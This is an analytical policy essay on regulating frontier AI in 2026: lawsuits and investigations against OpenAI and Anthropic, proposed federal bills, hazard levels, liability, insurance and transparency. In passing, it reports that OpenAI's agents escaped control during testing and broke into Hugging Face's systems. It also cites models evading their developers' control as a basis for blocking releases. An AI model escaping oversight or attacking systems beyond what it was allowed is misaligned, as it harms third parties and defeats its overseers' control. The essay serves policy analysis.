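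Money and careers also tie evaluators to the companies they examine. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Few people have the expertise. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge but make it hard to find an expert who has never worked for the companies under examination and does not hope to.

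### The first lawsuits and investigations

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, three months after a state official told legislators that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state's two main claims rest on laws much older and more general than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, as the company admitted to investigators, but told the public about only 27 of them.

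The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeable harm is also the basis of a security-by-design duty, so a successful nuisance claim could have wide effects. The court would in effect decide that a developer must guard the public against dangers it should have expected, even though no statute lists the safeguards. OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

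The unfair-practices claim depends more on what OpenAI said. Bonta alleges that its safety promises were deceptive. A company that promises little is harder to sue for deception, and state laws that hold developers to their own frameworks have the same weakness.

The possible fine depends on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the total would be about $265,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If each of a million misled users counted as one, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices as well, which may matter more than the fine to a company of this size.

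Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over alleged harm to consumers, including children, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

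The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry rests on the agency's existing consumer protection power over unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it act without a new AI law but gives it no technical standard for judging a safeguard.

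The European Commission has a law written for these models, the AI Act. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, following the summer's break-ins. The Commission would first have to overcome the argument that the Act exempts research and testing. If it succeeds, it could become the first authority to decide whether a developer's security was "adequate", and other developers would learn what counts as adequate.

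## Proposals for binding standards and the case against them

Officials have relied on general consumer law to pursue OpenAI and Anthropic because no American statute sets a minimum strength for a model's safeguards. Several proposals would set such a minimum or move closer to one, but none had become law by early December 2026. They differ mainly in who writes the standard, who tests the model and who can stop a release.

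### California's vetoed bill and the duty of care

California came closest to adopting binding standards in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harm, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would have done their own testing, and the state attorney general could have sued developers that violated these requirements.

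Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so the objection cannot fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The larger difference is that SB 53 omits the earlier bill's ban on unsafe releases and its general duty of reasonable care.

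The idea of a duty of care came up again in Congress. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

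A duty of care can stay current because what counts as reasonable changes with the technology. It can also demand more than the industry's usual practice. In 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held in 1932 that these owners should have, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. But the owners learned what the law required four years after the barges sank. Under a duty of care alone, AI developers and the public would likewise learn what security the law required only after the harm had happened.

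### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can block a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
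| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | The government, through its conditions for approval | Independent organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Nobody: it has no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | The government |

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, which would avoid the European dispute over unreleased models. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes civil penalties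 and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three, partly because the government could limit how fast a company's models gain capability.

Their main criticism is of the timetable. The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Congress will not pass the draft before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, since the sponsors are still asking for comments, so those measures would begin in July 2028 at the earliest.

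Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them.

If the regulator is short of staff, an emergency power lets unexamined models go on sale, while an approval requirement delays every model in the queue, including harmless ones. A regulator with a long queue may also start approving models it has barely tested. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a proposed release check by CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, would be binding only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also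 suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress pays for the evaluators.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Obernolte has not formally signed on to Trahan's revised version, though she says they are still talking. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the July bill in detail.

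That bill would have imposed obligations in tiers. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have had to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have had to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time.

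The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed the risk. This would set a legal standard for results, which SB 53 lacks, but it would be very hard to apply. For example, if a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that did $15 trillion in harm, the expected harm would be $150 billion and the model would pass. If the chance were 2%, the expected harm would be $300 billion and the model would fail. No verifier could determine with today's tests whether the chance was 1% or 2%. The standard would also let benefits to customers offset a risk to people who may never use the model.

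A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model under a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, or a final order lasting up to 90 days that could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The summary defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", so an unfixed jailbreak that gave anyone serious help with a weapon might qualify even if nobody was known to be planning an attack.

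The July bill would also have improved on the state laws by requiring developers to report the theft of model weights even if no one had been hurt, a difference that matters for weapons misuse. In return, it would have barred states from adding new requirements on transparency, audits or incident reports, a restriction aimed at laws such as SB 53. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

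The new regulator would have had 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers, a short time for an office that does not yet exist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes, in its title, that complaint about the July bill.

### Hazard levels and bans

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government write the standard itself. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into effect. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank and nuclear inspectors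 do.

A common scale for AI would be modeled on biosafety levels and nuclear hazard categories. A laboratory that handles a harmless strain of bacteria may work at an open bench, while one that handles Ebola needs sealed rooms and full-body suits with their own air supply. The laboratory cannot decide for itself that Ebola is a minor hazard. A common scale would likewise stop each AI developer from setting its own threshold.

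Assigning a level would be harder for AI models than for nuclear facilities or viruses. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can weigh. Virologists agreed on how to handle Ebola after seeing what it did to people. Skilled evaluators still disagree about whether a given AI model can replace an expert, and its level could change when someone connects it to a new tool. Six months is probably enough to write the levels down, but not to find tests that reliably sort models into them. Agencies could start with the lower boundary, where developers' definitions already look similar, and treat the upper ones as provisional.

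The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), written by Hamza Chaudhry and published on 4 December, goes further than any of the three bills. It would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. A ban would end the argument over how strong safeguards must be, because no safeguard would make a banned system legal. It would be easiest to justify for a model whose dangerous ability had no peaceful use. It would be harder to justify in biology, where it would deny access even to vetted vaccine researchers.

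### Anthropic's draft and the power to block

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The list omits chemical weapons, although Anthropic's own capability thresholds include them.

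Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This fear is reasonable, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor will rarely choose the strictest one. The July FRONTIER Act would still have had developers pay, but it would have let the government revoke a lax verifier's licence.

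To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. The draft would also stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk, so he thinks it would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now.

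Anthropic described the draft as sensible policies it had advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

There is good reason to limit the government's power, because officials could use a suspension to punish a company they disliked or extract favours from it. If a model earned $10 billion a year, a single 45-day suspension would cost its developer about $1.2 billion. Hashim himself thinks Anthropic wrote the draft after becoming the target of a capricious administration. But a jailbreak can spread in a day, and a court case can take months. The July FRONTIER Act offered a better compromise by letting the secretary act first, limiting how long the order lasts, and making the secretary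 justify it soon afterwards. A mistaken order under that system would waste a lot of money, but that is less serious than the many deaths that could result if a court acted too late.

### The White House accord, purchasing, certificates and export controls

The executive branch can put pressure on developers without waiting for Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges on outside evaluation under a White House accord in September 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. A company that missed the deadline would break a promise but would not violate a statute. The deadline also does not settle what the auditors should test or what result would be good enough.

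Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, an approval law would be a smaller change for the largest developers than it seems. It would mainly put the conditions in writing, which would help developers plan and make it harder for the next president to abandon those conditions.

Two of the four options in the RAND report by Mitch and colleagues, federal authorisation and industry certificates, depend on buyers. Under federal authorisation, agencies would set the standard, approved assessors would check whether developers met it, and agencies could refuse to buy from those that didn't, but those developers could still sell to everyone else. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's spending on rapid adoption of commercial AI at nearly $200 million in 2025, which would be about 1% of sales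 for a single developer with $20 billion in revenue. Federal authorisation could start sooner than any of the bills, and other buyers might copy the requirement, but a developer could afford to ignore it.

An industry certificate would depend even more on customers, who gain little personally from safeguards against misuse. The payment-card industry got around a similar problem because card companies could cut off a shop that ignored their security rules. The large cloud companies could do the same for AI by refusing to host uncertified models above a threshold. But several of them also develop AI or own stakes in AI developers, so they would be judging their competitors and their own investments.

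Export controls work through licences. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models to much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before most companies had to comply. Officials can attach conditions to a licence, such as secure storage at the receiving data centre, and can change them faster than Congress can amend a law. But the rule exempted published weights, and export controls suit protection against theft much better than protection against misuse, because an export licence for weights does nothing to stop a customer in the United States from getting a hosted model's help with a weapon.

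### Liability and insurance

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to prevent it. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm as the backstop that would attach consequences to other duties, but says the principle still has to be turned into a workable standard.

American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $60 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It prevents an expected $250 million in harm, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. Now suppose the developer is worth only $8 billion. Bankruptcy caps its loss at that amount, so the safeguard saves the company only $40 million in expected losses, less than it costs. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore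 too weak an incentive to prevent the worst disasters.

Compulsory insurance can fix part of this. Under a 1957 law, American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover about $16 billion per accident. An insurer could charge a developer less for stronger safeguards, much as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been hardly any from AI-assisted weapons. Commercial policies also often exclude chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks because one event could bankrupt the insurer.

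A victim's family would also have to prove that the attacker needed the model, which is hard when the attacker also had textbooks, videos and perhaps other models. The developer's usage records might settle this for a hosted model, but the developer has no such records for an open-weight model that others run. Courts are also reluctant to hold a seller liable for a customer's crime unless the seller should have expected it.

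Hashim and colleagues write that the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That fits an agent that breaks into another company's systems, but it is less clear that the provision would apply when a person uses a model's advice to make a weapon, because the harmful act is then that person's. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* says that legal protections designed for makers of military equipment can also shield AI companies when their models fail, even over risks the companies should have anticipated.

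### The case for transparency first

Those who would begin with transparency want the law to require developers to publish what they do, rather than relying on voluntary promises, and want binding standards to follow once the government knows what works. At present, a legislator who required safeguards to resist expert attack for a set number of hours would have to guess the number. A number set too low would lead officials to certify weak safeguards, while one set too high would keep useful models from the public for no benefit.

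AEI supports this order because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and Ziosi and colleagues value the evidence that disclosure would provide for later policy. Disclosure also has political support that stricter rules lack. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, even as governments have lost interest in tougher measures.

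Disclosure has sometimes changed behaviour by itself. After the Bhopal disaster, Congress required American factories to publish their annual releases of each listed toxic chemical. By the end of the 1990s, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list had fallen by nearly half. Other environmental rules and changes in how companies estimated their releases explain some of the fall, but executives also disliked appearing at the top of a list of polluters.

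The factories' reports worked partly because they contained comparable figures. A newspaper could rank two plants by the pounds of benzene they released, but it could not rank two AI developers by their safety frameworks, because these use different thresholds and baselines. A transparency law that required standard measures, such as each safeguard's miss rate and the hours experts spent attacking it, would produce reports much more like the factories' than SB 53 does.

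### The case for binding standards now

On 16 September 2026, a broad coalition, from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding rules. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for enforceable safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and federal law that leaves states free to go further.

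The signatories first object that voluntary agreements let companies decide what to disclose, and they say companies have not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models. The summer's events support this. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and the state with the leading transparency law concluded that the incident did not need to be reported. Disclosure also gives officials no power to act on what they learn. A developer could publish a report showing that its safeguards failed in half an hour, comply with a transparency law by doing so, and keep selling the model.

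The coalition also disputes the claim that the government should wait until it knows more. It argues that regulators can get much of the missing knowledge only by testing models themselves, and that a company that can refuse access will be most tempted to do so when the results look bad. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) takes a similar view of Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on developers' agreement for access. It lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers of access, of safety evidence before release and of a power to stop.

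The incidents that prompted the letter, in which agents escaped control and attacked computer systems, are good evidence that a developer's own controls can fail and that outsiders may learn of it late. They don't show how strong a safeguard against weapons misuse should be, and the letter leaves that to whoever writes the standards. The letter therefore makes a stronger case for compulsory access and outside testing than for any particular pass mark.

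Some developers now accept part of the case for binding standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that governments should enact safety and security requirements and strengthen public institutions that test models before release. It also favors starting with safeguards that most people agree on and tightening them with experience, which leaves open how strict the first requirements would be.

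### Rules that are out of date before they start

Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Anthropic kept releasing versions of Mythos at its 2026 pace, it would release about nine more in that time. A statute that named today's safeguards would by then require some safeguards that developers had good reasons to replace.

This objection is decisive against writing techniques into a statute but much weaker against letting an agency specify them. Congress can set the aim in law, for instance that a model must resist misuse by a skilled amateur, and let the agency revise the tests and pass marks. The July FRONTIER Act used this approach for its framework requirements and coverage thresholds. Anthropic's draft did not, so only Congress could have strengthened it.

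Agencies are slow too. They usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer them and then defend the result in court. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so Congress would need to grant the power explicitly. Even so, a test that an agency can update every year is likely to keep up with the technology better than a statute that Congress may not reopen for a decade.

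### Small firms and large ones

A start-up may have no spare staff to write a safety framework or go through an audit. The usual response is to exempt start-ups. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor, and Congressman Jay Obernolte's office argues in a release that tying the FRONTIER Act's duties to heavy spending on AI development spares smaller innovators unnecessary paperwork.

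The July bill weakened this sensible spending test by also requiring revenue above $50 million. Like the state laws, it would have let a well-funded laboratory with few customers avoid the framework and the audit.

The opposite worry is that large developers welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models when governments first took up the issue. If compliance cost $30 million a year, that would be 0.15% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales and 15% for one with $200 million. Licensing adds to the smaller developer's disadvantage if it is new to the market, because an established company can sell its last approved model while it waits for the next to be approved, whereas a newcomer has nothing to sell.

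For a company training frontier models, though, $30 million is only 3% of a $1 billion development budget. The cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than such a rule would. Anthropic's draft also fits the theory poorly, because a company that wanted regulation as a barrier would be unlikely to ask for evaluators who certify themselves. The risk of entrenchment is more serious if incumbents help write the tests, since they can choose ones that their own safeguards already pass. Publishing the tests and letting outside experts challenge them would reduce that risk, except for the weapons questions that must stay secret.

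### Foreign and open-weight developers

An American licence would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a capable model, and an attacker needs only one model without effective safeguards. Strict American rules could make the problem worse. If American developers stopped publishing weights, businesses that wanted to run their own models would use foreign ones, and American researchers would have less influence over how those models were trained.

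For weapons misuse, this is the hardest objection to answer, and governments can only partly answer it. A country can apply its rules to every company that sells there, as the EU does, and can require cloud companies to check the models they host. Neither measure affects someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home. The Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for what it calls "irreversible release", but Parliament cannot impose them on a developer with no business in Britain.

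The objection is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. Rules for closed models, like security for their weights, still delay attackers until open models catch up. Foreign governments also have their own reasons to avoid a pandemic, so an American standard could become the basis of an agreement, and the United States would have nothing to offer in such talks without one. But a law's supporters should not promise more than a delay unless other countries adopt similar rules. The shorter that delay, the more a government should spend on measures that work regardless of which model an attacker uses, such as screening DNA orders.

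### Thin evidence of harm

No mass-casualty attack with a biological or chemical weapon is known to have depended on an AI model. The best laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no clear benefit. Opponents of binding rules can fairly ask why the public should accept definite losses now, such as delayed models and blocked research, to prevent a harm that nobody has shown.

One answer is to calculate how much the rules would have to reduce risk to justify their cost. US transport regulators value a prevented death at about $13 million. On that basis, an attack that killed 100,000 people would do $1.3 trillion in harm. Binding rules that cost society $500 million a year would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by 1 in 2,600.

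Nobody can confirm that a rule has met that target, because a country could wait for centuries without telling a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. The same reasoning could justify almost any precaution if someone imagined a large enough disaster. The calculation is useful mainly for comparing duties. Screening requests with a classifier adds about 1% to a model's running cost, so weak evidence of danger is enough to justify it. A licence that delayed every frontier model by six months could cost tens of billions of dollars and slow medical research, so its supporters need much better evidence that the delay would prevent attacks.
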